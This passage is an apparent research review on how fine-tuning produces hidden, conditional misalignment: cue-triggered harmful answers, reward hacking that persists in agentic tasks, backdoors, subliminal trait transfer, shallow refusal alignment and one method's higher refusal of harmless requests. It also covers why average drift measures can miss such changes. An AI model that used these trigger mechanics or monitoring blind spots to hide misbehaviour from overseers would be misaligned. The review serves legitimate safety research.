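The gap is large in every run, so it is unlikely to be due to one random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a training run). The other datasets gave mixed results. After training on the fish-recipe dataset, 5.4% of the model's answers to plain questions were misaligned, compared with 17.8% when the prompt included a sea-themed cue and 25.3% when it included a sentence about cooking. Four fifths of the recipes in training were safe, yet the bad behaviour seems to be triggered by cooking in general as well as by fish. The mixtures of insecure code and chat had little effect, with at most 2.5% misaligned answers with or without the coding prompt. So the most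 striking results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 don't carry over to every model.

Mai and Kaczér also tested why the cue works. They describe a prompt as a situation followed by a request. In a training set of bad security advice, every prompt has a security situation and every answer is harmful. Adding general safe examples doesn't break this link, because none of them combines a security situation with a good answer. The model can then use the situation alone as its cue, which is simpler than detecting whether the user wants security advice.

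To break the link, they copied sentences about the user's situation from the harmful training prompts and put them in front of ordinary safe questions, leaving the good answers unchanged. In a typical example, a user feels overwhelmed by security alerts and then asks for the Instagram account of a character from *Frozen*. The set of general safe examples was 20% the size of the harmful data, and these copies replaced half of it. With general safe examples alone, the cue produced misaligned answers 18.9% of the time for security, 41.9% for legal advice and 58.2% for medical advice. With the copies, the rates fell to 2.6%, 6.1% and 12.8%. Duplicating the safe examples without the added sentence didn't help, which is strong evidence that the reduction comes from pairing the situation with a good answer.

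Some cued prompts may really be requests for advice on the training topic. If a user describes a divorce and then complains about her husband, for example, bad legal advice is what the model learned to give. To check this, Mai and Kaczér had a judge model sort the prompts. On those that clearly asked about something else, models trained with general safe examples still gave misaligned answers 17.0%, 35.9% and 52.4% of the time.

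Mai and Kaczér want the narrow fault to remain after the repair, for the same reason as in Kaczér and colleagues' study of drift penalties. The security model then gave misaligned answers to 1.2% of the plain questions and 2.6% of the cued ones, but to 92.9% of the questions about security.

### Benign training afterwards

A developer who finds emergent misalignment may try to train it away. Dubiński and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 benign conversations. After 10,000 conversations, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did about as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it.

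The ratio makes this sound worse than it is. The 0.41% rate is about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs), compared with about one without the cue. Benign training removed nearly all of the conditional misalignment along with the general kind, and it did far better than mixing. Dubiński and colleagues also found leftover conditional misalignment in GPT-4.1 and in DeepSeek-V3.1, which they trained on up to about 43,000 benign conversations. The result matters mainly for a developer whose model answers millions of coding prompts, because a 0.41% rate would then mean thousands of bad replies.

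A more worrying case comes from a setting much closer to commercial training. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that became broadly misaligned after learning reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded instead of doing the task. The researchers then gave the models the usual safety training (reinforcement learning from human feedback on chat-like prompts). Dubiński and colleagues report that the misalignment afterwards disappeared on chat-like tests but persisted on agentic tasks, in which a model works through several steps and uses tools. Up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on some agentic tests. MacDiarmid and colleagues call this context-dependent misalignment.

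No one had prepared a mixture of poisonous and safe recipes here, and the context is not rare, since agentic work can be a large part of what a commercial model does. If the reference set reflected this use, the share $w$ in the dilution formula would be substantial and the average would probably reveal the problem, but for a set of chat prompts, however large, $w$ is zero.

### Training prompts that excuse the behaviour

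The remaining technique keeps the harmful answers in the training data and changes the prompts around them. Betley and colleagues had already tried a version of this with their educational dataset, where the answers contain the same insecure code but the user asks for it openly, for instance to teach a security class. Models trained on this data gave aligned answers to the standard questions. Betley and colleagues suggested that a legitimate request lets the model learn the behaviour without learning bad intentions.

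Dubiński and colleagues trained seven GPT-4.1 models on the same data and wrapped each standard question in a similar message, in which the user says they are preparing class materials and includes a note that the answer contains no intentional errors. Misaligned answers rose from almost none to an average of 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero under the same wrapper, so the wrapper alone does not cause the misaligned answers.

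GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with this wrapper and 0.4% when the question appeared inside a code template. The result for GPT-4.1 also depends on which model wrote the training answers. The original insecure code came from Anthropic's Claude, and training on it led to misaligned answers 8.0% of the time under the wrapper. When the researchers instead trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code it had written itself for the same requests, the rate was 0%. With a different way of generating the code, the rates were 7.3% for Claude's code and 0.05% for GPT-4.1's own.

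Inoculation prompting turns the educational excuse into a general method. During training, the developer uses a fixed system prompt to request the unwanted behaviour or describe it as acceptable, then removes the prompt before using the model. The developer hopes that the model will associate the behaviour with the instruction and behave normally without it. MacDiarmid and colleagues report that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% and that Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude.

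Dubiński and colleagues trained eight GPT-4.1 models on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models later gave misaligned answers under the same prompt, which proves little because the prompt calls for malice. But they also gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts, such as one describing the model as truth-seeking. The original GPT-4.1 and models trained on secure code did not do this under the harmless prompts.

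Another experiment used 90 innocuous facts that match Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, among 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions asked for the reply in an unusual format. An earlier team had found that a model trained on this data takes on Hitler's persona when a prompt asks for that format. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models on the data with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked each model for its name in the unusual format, 1,000 times per system prompt. Without a system prompt, nine of the ten almost never answered "Hitler", whereas models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. With the inoculation prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%. It was also substantial under a prompt with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

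These results vary widely from one training run to the next. Under the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some inoculated models never called themselves Hitler, while others did so 90% of the time. The same prompt raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models trained without inoculation, so inoculation doesn't fully explain the effect. When the researchers trained with a different inoculation prompt, about a well-known person from the 20th century, only close paraphrases of it brought the persona back. Dubiński and colleagues treat the two cases as examples of what can happen, not as a dependable pattern.

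### Whose answers the model trains on

Anthropic uses inoculation in reinforcement learning, where a model usually trains on answers it has just written itself. This is called on-policy training. Most of the experiments above were off-policy, meaning that another model wrote the answers, and this difference could matter. Dubiński and colleagues compared the two kinds of training using trivia questions and obviously false answers. Their inoculation prompt told the model to answer trivia incorrectly and to handle everything else truthfully and helpfully, so misaligned answers to the standard questions go against the prompt.

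A model trained on its own unaltered answers would hardly change, so the experiment used only answers that passed an arbitrary filter, such as having no word that begins with "a". The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers when the inoculation prompt is present. The last two rows come from a second version of the experiment with a longer prompt and a different filter.

| Model | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
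|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, longer prompt | 18.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, longer prompt | 16.1 | 15.1 |

On-policy training helped GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 but made almost no difference to Qwen3-32B. This may be partly because only 22% of Qwen's own answers passed the first filter, so those that remained were not typical of the model. With another filter, which 45% of its answers passed, misalignment was 2.3% after on-policy training and 11.5% after off-policy training. For GPT-4.1, the remaining risk after on-policy training was limited to the exact inoculation prompt, which an ordinary user is unlikely to type. Prompts with a similar or opposite meaning produced no misaligned answers.

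The researchers also varied how unusual the training answers were for the model. They collected false answers from five models and ranked them by how likely the model was to give them before this training. When DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on the most probable answers, 0.2% of its replies under the inoculation prompt were misaligned. The rate was 8.7% for the fourth of the five ranks and 7.4% for the last, which held the least probable answers. Qwen3-32B's rate rose from 2.7% for the first rank to 15.8% for the fourth.

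These results give some support to using average drift as a measure. Shenfeld and colleagues found that models drift less when they train on their own answers, and here the same kind of data led to less conditional misalignment. High drift on the training prompts might therefore be a useful warning that a model has learned to misbehave when a particular context triggers it. This connection is only a plausible guess, because Dubiński and colleagues did not measure drift.

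Training on reasoning also seemed to help, though most of the improvement must have another cause. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training answers came with the written reasoning that had led to them, but it also fell to 6.3% in a version with the reasoning removed. One possible cause is answer length. According to the paper's description of its filters, the answers behind the 18.4% figure had at most 8 words, and those behind the two lower figures had at least 20.

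### Does a changed prompt explain inoculation?

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that researchers have partly misread why inoculation works. When a model is trained with one system prompt and tested with another, the change of context alone may make anything it learned show less. To separate this effect from inoculation itself, they trained models with irrelevant system prompts, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus, and tested them without these prompts.

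In most of Riché and Warncke's seven setups, at least one irrelevant prompt also suppressed traits that the model would otherwise have shown. With insecure code, emergent misalignment was clearly weaker even when the researchers trained with Qwen's default system prompt and tested with a different neutral one. Rewording the inoculation prompt thousands of times, so that no fixed wording could become a cue, often brought the unwanted trait back. One exception was a test that taught a model to write in Spanish and in capital letters, where irrelevant prompts made the traits spread more. Each data point also comes from a single training run. Riché and Warncke think earlier results point in the right direction but that the size of the effect is in doubt.

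Their objection weakens the claim that inoculation removes bad behaviour, but it does not make a clean average more reliable. It implies that any constant feature of the training prompts can become a cue for the behaviour, even an unrelated one. A developer who measures drift with a different default prompt from the one used in training could get a reassuring figure only because the cue is missing.

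Later experiments fit this reading. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) tested inoculation on six combinations of model and unwanted trait, with traits ranging from flattery to dangerous medical advice, and found that the traits still appeared under unrelated prompts. They reduced this leakage by repeating the 5% of training examples that were free of the trait until they made up a quarter of the training data, and by pairing them with many different prompts. As with the copied sentences in *ContextLift*, the training data has to include good behaviour in varied contexts.

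*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a made-up token in its inoculation prompts. Every cue that contained the token raised misalignment. Negated versions of the prompt often raised it too, though the size of the effect varied widely between training runs.

### Brittle effects and artificial data

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Emergent Mirage* that emergent misalignment itself is more brittle than earlier work suggests. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe financial advice, then on the risky advice again, and asked it the eight standard questions at regular intervals. The risky advice made the model misaligned, as in earlier studies. About 40 safe examples then sharply reduced the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. A small amount of safe data seemed to reverse the misalignment and protect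 the model from it afterwards.

The protection depended on the safe answers being much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, it disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. They conclude that both misalignment and recovery depend heavily on superficial properties of the training data.

Reply length explains the apparent cure in this experiment but not the misalignment, which appeared before any safe data was added. The study also covers only one model and mainly one dataset. Even so, if a feature as trivial as length can determine whether misalignment shows, a good result on one set of prompts gives a developer only weak evidence about prompts that differ in some trivial way.

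Nearly all of these experiments use artificial data, such as poisonous recipes, that no company would deliberately train its model on. Dubiński and colleagues accept that supervised fine-tuning on such data is a toy setting, and they did not test reinforcement learning. However, they argue that the necessary conditions are common in practice. Commercial training sets combine material from many teams and suppliers, often in different formats, so a faulty batch is likely to have features that distinguish it from the rest. Murray and colleagues have found accidental cues of this general sort in leading models.

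This kind of misbehaviour may not require openly harmful training examples either. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models fine-tuned only on answers that were appropriate in their own setting, so a developer checking every example for harmful content would have found nothing to remove. The models then carried the same behaviour into settings where it was wrong. Misaligned answers to questions about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, depending on the model. On privacy, they rose from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. The researchers matched each training set to a domain where they expected trouble, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary fine-tuning goes wrong.

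## Is the change confined to a few output tokens?

In the conditional misalignment experiments, the harmful behaviour affected only a small share of prompts. The dilution formula also contains the factor $k/T$, the share of each reply that a shift occupies, so averaging can hide even a shift that affects every prompt. Studies that compare two models token by token, starting with Qi and colleagues' work on safety training, provide evidence of how small $k/T$ is.

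### Safety training and the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of two open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with their base versions, which had learned only to continue text. The divergence was concentrated in the first few tokens, a pattern called shallow safety alignment. They computed it on a fixed set of harmful answers, with the chat model as the first argument. A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards wrote these answers in response to 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI safety benchmark.

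The low divergence later in these answers means the chat model continues a harmful answer much as the base model would. A model with shallow safety alignment therefore becomes less safe when its reply does not open with a refusal.

The high divergence at the start doesn't prove that safety training changed the opening, because the chat models had also learned to hold a conversation, which could affect how they begin a reply. More direct evidence comes from a second experiment, which started the base models' replies with a refusal phrase and let the models continue. Without the phrase, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, as judged by GPT-4. With the phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. It was 14.4% with "I apologize" and 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%.

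The base models had no safety training, and they continued the refusal because refusals in ordinary text rarely turn into help. A few tokens can therefore produce most of the difference in behaviour between a base model and its chat version. The chat models did rely on such tokens. More than 96% of their replies to the harmful instructions began with one of a few stock phrases. One refusal by the Llama chat model was 325 tokens long, so if its first five tokens determine the rest, $k/T$ is about 1.5%.

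Fine-tuning can undo safety training at the same few positions. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples and tracked its divergence from the original. After six weight updates, the share of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. The divergence was far larger at early positions than at later ones, and the training loss and its gradient were also largest at the early positions.

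They then designed a fine-tuning method that restrains changes mainly in the first tokens, and found that it made the model's safety training more durable. This supports the idea that the early changes cause the loss of safety.

### Why training changes the opening most

Qi and colleagues attribute the concentration to the examples used in safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, people write example answers to harmful requests, and nobody naturally starts to help and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own replies. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so it gets almost no training in recovering from one.

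Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, propose an explanation based on how the weights change. They start from autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a language model to carry on in the direction a text has already taken. In its idealised form, for any small $\varepsilon$ there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model is almost certain of every next token in the training reply:

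$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) > 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c.$$

Refusal is roughly a change confined to a few output tokens. The base model assigns low probability to "I cannot" after a harmful request, but given those words, it can predict much of what follows.

Training changes confident predictions very little. To predict a token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. With the usual loss, $-\log \pi(y_t)$, the gradient that raises the correct token's score has size $1 - \pi(y_t)$, which is 0.95 if the model gave that token a probability of 5% and 0.01 if it gave 99%. Lyu and colleagues prove a more general version for all the scores at once. Where the model is nearly certain, changing the scores hardly changes the probabilities.

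Suppose that a small change in the weights can change the scores at a rate of at most $C$. By the chain rule, the probabilities at any position after $t_c$ can then change at a rate of at most $C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. Because the gradient of the loss is a sum of one term per token, this limit on later positions means that the early tokens dominate the gradient. The result also covers direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies.

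That argument applies to a single update, but it can be repeated for later ones. The first update barely changes the later predictions, so the model is still confident about them and the second update also changes them little. Lyu and colleagues bound how fast this confidence can fall over a fixed number of updates. If the learning rate is small enough, the trained model ends up close to the base model at every position after $t_c$, even though the training data contained whole refusals.

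The theorem covers only training that moves the weights a limited distance, because the permitted learning rate shrinks as the number of updates grows. Real models also satisfy the assumption only loosely. Using 256 harmful instructions, Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that two Llama base models gave to the next token of harmful answers and refusals. The probabilities rose sharply after the first positions, then levelled off closer to 0.5 than to 1. The researchers present this as evidence for a softer form of autoregressive consistency.

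The difference between a probability of 0.5 and 1 matters a great deal for the argument, because at 0.5 the gradient on the correct token's score still has a magnitude of 0.5. A reply has many more late tokens than early ones, so the late tokens would dominate if all these gradients pulled the weights in the same direction. But they may largely cancel, because they average to zero at positions where the model's probabilities match how refusals usually continue. Training would then still concentrate on the opening, where the base model's predictions are furthest from the training data. The theorem doesn't cover this case, so it makes a concentration on early tokens plausible but doesn't explain how strong it is.

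### Reinforcement learning on reasoning

Training for better reasoning can also change a model's next-token predictions at only a few positions. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team studied reinforcement learning in which a program rewards the model if its final answer is correct. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained from it, one using the DAPO recipe and the other SimpleRL. The trained models wrote 32 responses to each problem from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The team then calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the base model at every token.

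On the 2024 problems, the divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. DAPO probably changed more positions because it has no penalty on drift and lets a single update raise an unlikely token's probability further. Similar patterns appeared in smaller Qwen models, in Mistral-Small-24B and on a set of difficult science questions.

Part of this sparsity could come from how the team measured it. For the main results, they kept only the most probable tokens at each position, up to a total probability of 70%. If one model gives a token 75% probability and the other gives it 99%, both truncated distributions contain only that token, and their divergence is zero. But when the team repeated the calculation with estimates of the full distributions, the vast majority of positions still showed almost no divergence.

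Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, so even if the remaining 2% of positions in the SimpleRL model all reached that maximum, they would add only 0.014 nats to the per-token mean. Yet the model's accuracy on the 2024 problems was 25.5%, compared with 8.2% for the base model.

To test whether the few changed positions caused this improvement, the team let one model write the response and swapped in tokens from the other wherever the divergence exceeded a small threshold. After a set number of swaps, the first model finished the response alone. The table gives the average number of swaps that brought accuracy roughly to the other model's level, excluding cases in which both models chose the same token.

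| Problems and training recipe | Model that wrote most of the response | Tokens swapped | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, SimpleRL | Base | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| 2024, SimpleRL | Trained | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| 2024, DAPO | Base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| 2024, DAPO | Trained | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| 2025, SimpleRL | Base | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
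| 2025, SimpleRL | Trained | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
| 2025, DAPO | Base | 230 (6.5%) | 5.0% | over 33% |
| 2025, DAPO | Trained | 181 (9.9%) | 32.0% | under 4.5% |

Swapping in a few dozen of SimpleRL's tokens gave the base model the whole gain in accuracy, and swapping out a similar number removed it. Together, these results are strong evidence that these tokens account for the gain. DAPO's gain depends on more tokens, but still at most about a tenth of the response. Small differences in the table, such as the base model with 13 swaps scoring slightly higher than the trained model, mean little because each year's competition has only 30 problems.

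It may seem obvious that copying the trained model wherever the two disagree would reproduce its accuracy. The chain rule for KL divergence shows why it isn't. Suppose that the base model writes a response but takes its next token from the trained model wherever their divergence exceeds $\varepsilon$. The swapped positions then add nothing to the divergence between this mixture and the trained model, and each of the $N_0$ other positions adds at most $\varepsilon$, so

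$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{mix}} \,\|\, P_{\text{trained}}) \le \varepsilon \, \mathbb{E}[N_0].$$

With a threshold of 0.03 nats and a response of about 1,000 tokens, the right-hand side is about 30 nats, which would allow completely different responses. The mathematics therefore didn't guarantee the result. In this experiment, the many small differences below the threshold had little effect on accuracy.

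The decisive tokens are harder to locate than in a refusal. On average, divergence was highest at the beginning of a response and rose slightly at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. But individual responses varied widely, with large divergences scattered throughout. Accuracy also changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so no single token determined the outcome.

The changes at these positions were also often unremarkable, and many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader. Where the divergence was high, the trained model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's first choices at these positions had a probability below 1% in the base model. If training raises a token's probability from 30% to nearly 100%, the KL divergence of the new model from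 the base model at that position is only about 1.2 nats.

### Hidden signals in training data

A few tokens can also carry most of the signal that teaches a model a new trait. In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through data that appear unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect using a teacher model whose system prompt made it prefer owls. A student model trained on number sequences written by the teacher came to prefer owls too. The same method can transmit misalignment.

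Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measured how strongly each number sequence carries such a trait. For a prompt $p$ and a response $r$, they define the preference gap as

$$G(p, r) = \log P(r \mid s_{\text{biased}}, p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(r \mid s_k, p),$$

where $s_{\text{biased}}$ is a system prompt that gives the model the trait and $s_1, \dots, s_K$ are neutral system prompts. The gap is large if the response is much more likely with the biased prompt than without it. Averaged over the teacher's own responses, it equals the mean KL divergence between the teacher under the biased prompt and the teacher under each neutral one, so it is closely related to the drift measures discussed above.

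The gap is a difference in log-probabilities, so it is the sum of a contribution from each token, some positive and some negative. Liu and colleagues took the absolute values of these contributions and calculated what share of their total came from the five largest in each sequence. This share averaged 71% across 7,404 sequences from a misaligned teacher and 67% across 7,288 sequences from a teacher that preferred owls.

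The five largest contributions would hold more than an even share even by chance, so these percentages need a baseline. In related data from the same study, the sequences with the largest gaps averaged about 40 tokens. If the contributions in a 40-token sequence were random draws from a normal distribution, the five largest would hold about 30% of the total. The measured shares are more than twice that, so the concentration is probably real.

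An earlier result suggests that these tokens also matter for training. Liu and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues studied positions where teachers with different biases choose different tokens. Students still acquired the trait when the training loss covered only these positions, and acquired it less when the loss excluded them.

This evidence compares one model under different system prompts, so it concerns the training data, not the student's drift. The signal may be concentrated in five tokens of a number sequence even if the student's behaviour changes in many kinds of conversation. In the experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, misaligned answers rose from zero to 29.5%, and answers that named the owl rose from 1.1% to 30.7%, though the owl result varied greatly between training runs. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, misaligned answers stayed below 1%.

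Liu and colleagues also tried two penalties to prevent the transfer, one on overall KL divergence and one on movement towards the specific trait. The targeted penalty reduced misaligned answers in the Qwen model from 29.5% to 6.4% with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. Bringing misalignment at least as low with the general penalty lowered accuracy by about 12 points. Penalising all drift is therefore an inefficient way to block this change, but the targeted penalty works only if the developer already knows which trait to look for.

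### Training that changes more of the reply

Changes are much less sparse after supervised fine-tuning. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 examples of another model's reasoning and compared the result with the DAPO model. The fine-tuned model diverged sharply from the base model at many more positions than the DAPO model did. Its divergence was higher throughout the response, though still greatest at the opening. It also more often chose tokens that the base model had ranked low.

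The weights show the same contrast. With equal amounts of data and training steps, supervised fine-tuning changed the 32-billion-parameter model's weights, relative to their size, about 2.4 times as much as reinforcement learning did. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the ratio was about 7.

The training method may not be the only reason for this. The supervised examples came from a different model, so Qwen had to learn that model's style as well as its reasoning, while reinforcement learning used Qwen's own responses. Supervised training on Qwen's own correct answers might produce sparser changes. This would fit Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that drift depends on how much the training answers differ from what the model already writes.

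Widespread changes make the mean a better measure of overall change, but they also raise the background $b$ in the dilution formula. Harmful changes in a few tokens could therefore easily go unnoticed after fine-tuning on another model's answers.

Safety training can also affect later tokens in a reply. Qi and colleagues added training examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The resulting model diverged more from the base model at later tokens of harmful answers, and it was harder to misuse.

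In 2026, Lyu and colleagues tested this approach again, along with their own method, on the Llama-2-7B chat model. Their method looks for the point in a reply where the model would be most likely to continue with harmful content, and trains it to return to the refusal from there. They measured how often each model continued harmful content that had already appeared, at the start of its reply or later. The percentages below are for harmful passages of the same length as those used in training.

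| Safety training | Harmful content at the start | Harmful content later on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals only | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 9.0 | 22.3 |
| Recovery at any point | 11.0 | 3.4 |

Training on harmful openings reduced harmful replies throughout, but they remained common when the harmful content appeared later in the reply. Training for recovery at any point cut the rate in those later cases from 80.4% to 3.4%. These rates imply a large divergence between the two models late in the reply. By the two-bin inequality used earlier, the KL divergence between their continuations after that point must average at least 1.4 nats, with the model trained to recover at any point as the first argument. Shallow safety alignment is therefore a common result of current training methods, not an unavoidable property of language models.

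Other researchers deliberately use this concentration. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision such as "comply" or "refuse", and only then the reply. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reinforcement learning raised the average share of safe responses on five multi-turn conversation tests from 66.3% to 90.4%. On one test, it also raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused from 8.0% to 20.4%. Per-token divergence showed that the training had mainly changed the short deliberation before the reply.

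For a model like this, the measured drift depends on which tokens are included. Before training, the model already wrote a safe reply when its deliberation ended in "refuse". If a developer leaves the deliberation out of the average and gives both models the same decision, their replies may show little divergence, even though the models would usually reach different decisions on their own.

### When a per-token mean misleads

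Per-token divergence compares both models on the same preceding text, so a difference in a decision shows up only at the token where they would choose differently. The replies they would write on their own may differ completely from that point. But when both are given the same opening, they may continue it in almost the same way, so the later tokens mostly lower the average.

In an invented example, the original model refuses a certain request 99% of the time, the fine-tuned model refuses it 1% of the time, and the two models continue any given opening identically. The divergence at the opening is 4.5 nats in either direction. The per-token mean is 0.09 nats for a 50-token reply but 0.0045 nats for a 1,000-token reply, although the longer reply may well contain more harmful detail. Suppose a different fine-tuning run changes only the model's style and moves every position by 0.05 nats. With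 1,000-token replies, the harmless run's mean is eleven times that of the run that removed the refusals.

The per-token mean is least reliable for long replies that depend on a few token choices, as refusals and step-by-step reasoning typically do. It is also poor for comparing training methods that spread their changes differently. Reinforcement learning can triple accuracy and leave the mean low. Supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers can raise the mean largely by changing the wording.

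The mean is more informative when replies are short or when a change affects most positions. For example, if fine-tuning removes a model's learned ability to recover from harmful content at any point, the original and fine-tuned models will diverge at many positions of a harmful answer. The developer would still have to compare them on harmful requests, since the loss may not show up on general prompts.

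Measuring only the first few tokens would avoid much of the dilution in the refusal example. It would work poorly for the reasoning models, because their decisive tokens can occur anywhere in a response of 1,000 tokens or more.

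## Does a conditional change leave a trace on ordinary prompts?

If none of the reference prompts contains the cue, even a drift measure computed on the right tokens will miss a conditional change unless fine-tuning has also altered the model's predictions on ordinary prompts. Such a side effect seems likely because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, but the model could also learn to recognise the cue and behave exactly as before when the cue is absent. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that a backdoor, a hidden behaviour tied to a planted trigger, can in principle be undetectable.

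The answer also depends on what a developer wants to find out. Noticing that a model has changed is much easier than identifying what it has learned to do. A developer who knows the new behaviour may still not know which prompts trigger it.

### Why benign training may leave a trace

Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to mention whales after a trigger and to answer normally otherwise. At each position of a normal training answer, the usual loss lowers the score of every wrong token in proportion to its current probability. If the model gives "whale" a probability of one in a million in the middle of an answer about taxes, the example lowers the score of "whale" by a millionth as much as if the model had been certain to write it. Normal examples therefore stop the model from talking about whales on ordinary prompts, but they do little to lower a probability that has risen but is still too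 small to show in its replies.

Average KL divergence is also barely affected by such a change, because it weights each token's log-ratio by the token's probability. If fine-tuning raises a token from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million, the log-ratio is 4.6, but the divergence, computed with the new model first, is only 0.0000036 nats. A thousand tokens could rise this much and add less than 0.004 nats, which is less than half the background of 0.01 nats per token in the earlier examples. A method that compares the scores directly could still detect the change, especially if the same tokens rise on every prompt.

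### Noticing a change from a single letter

Very short, unrelated prompts are enough to show that a model has changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, wanted to know whether companies that offer models over the internet quietly alter them. They sent each model the letter "x" and asked for one token of output. Some services also return the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. Chauvin and colleagues collected ten responses from each of two versions, averaged each token's log-probability within each group, and calculated the mean absolute difference:

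$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|,$$

where $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the two averages for token $i$. They needed repeated responses because the log-probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same. To judge whether $S$ was unusually large, they shuffled the twenty responses into two random groups many times and counted how often the shuffled groups differed at least as much as the real ones.

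The test covered 290 altered versions of five open models. Some had been fine-tuned on ordinary chat, and others had missing weights or added noise. The method scored 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means every altered model looks more different than every unaltered one. Comparing answers to 100 algebra questions scored 0.878. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so the clearer advantage is price. At GPT-4.1 rates, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year instead of $332. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but every method had difficulty detecting changes made through small adapters.

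This is good evidence that fine-tuning usually disturbs predictions on unrelated prompts. It is less useful to the developer, who already knows that the weights have changed and would get the same result from a harmless training run. None of the 290 versions had a planted trigger, so the experiment doesn't show how large a trace a conditional behaviour leaves.

### Amplifying the difference

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), by Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath, proposes a way to see what the new behaviour is. Logit difference amplification takes the change in each token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability, and exaggerates it:

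$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}}), \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

The softmax function turns these scores into amplified probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The software draws every token of the reply from these probabilities. Each token's amplified probability is proportional to $p_{\text{after}}\,(p_{\text{after}}/p_{\text{before}})^{\alpha}$, so amplification pushes the token's probability further in the direction fine-tuning moved it.

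In an invented example, a model chooses between a good token and a bad one, and fine-tuning raises the probability of the bad one from 0.01% to 0.1%. If the good token's logit is fixed at 0, the bad token's logit rises from about −9.2 to −6.9. With $\alpha = 1$, the amplified logit is

$$-6.9 + (-6.9 + 9.2) = -4.6,$$

and softmax gives $e^{-4.6}/(1 + e^{-4.6})$, or about 1%. With $\alpha = 3$, the bad token comes up half the time. The KL divergence between the two original distributions is only 0.0014 nats.

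Goodfire fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with about a billion parameters, on mixtures of good and bad medical advice, then asked it an unrelated question about being fed up with one's husband. When 5% of the advice was bad, 1 in 10,000 replies was harmful. Amplification at $\alpha = 0.3$ raised the rate to 1 in 30. A tester would need about 30,000 ordinary samples, or about 90 amplified ones, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply.

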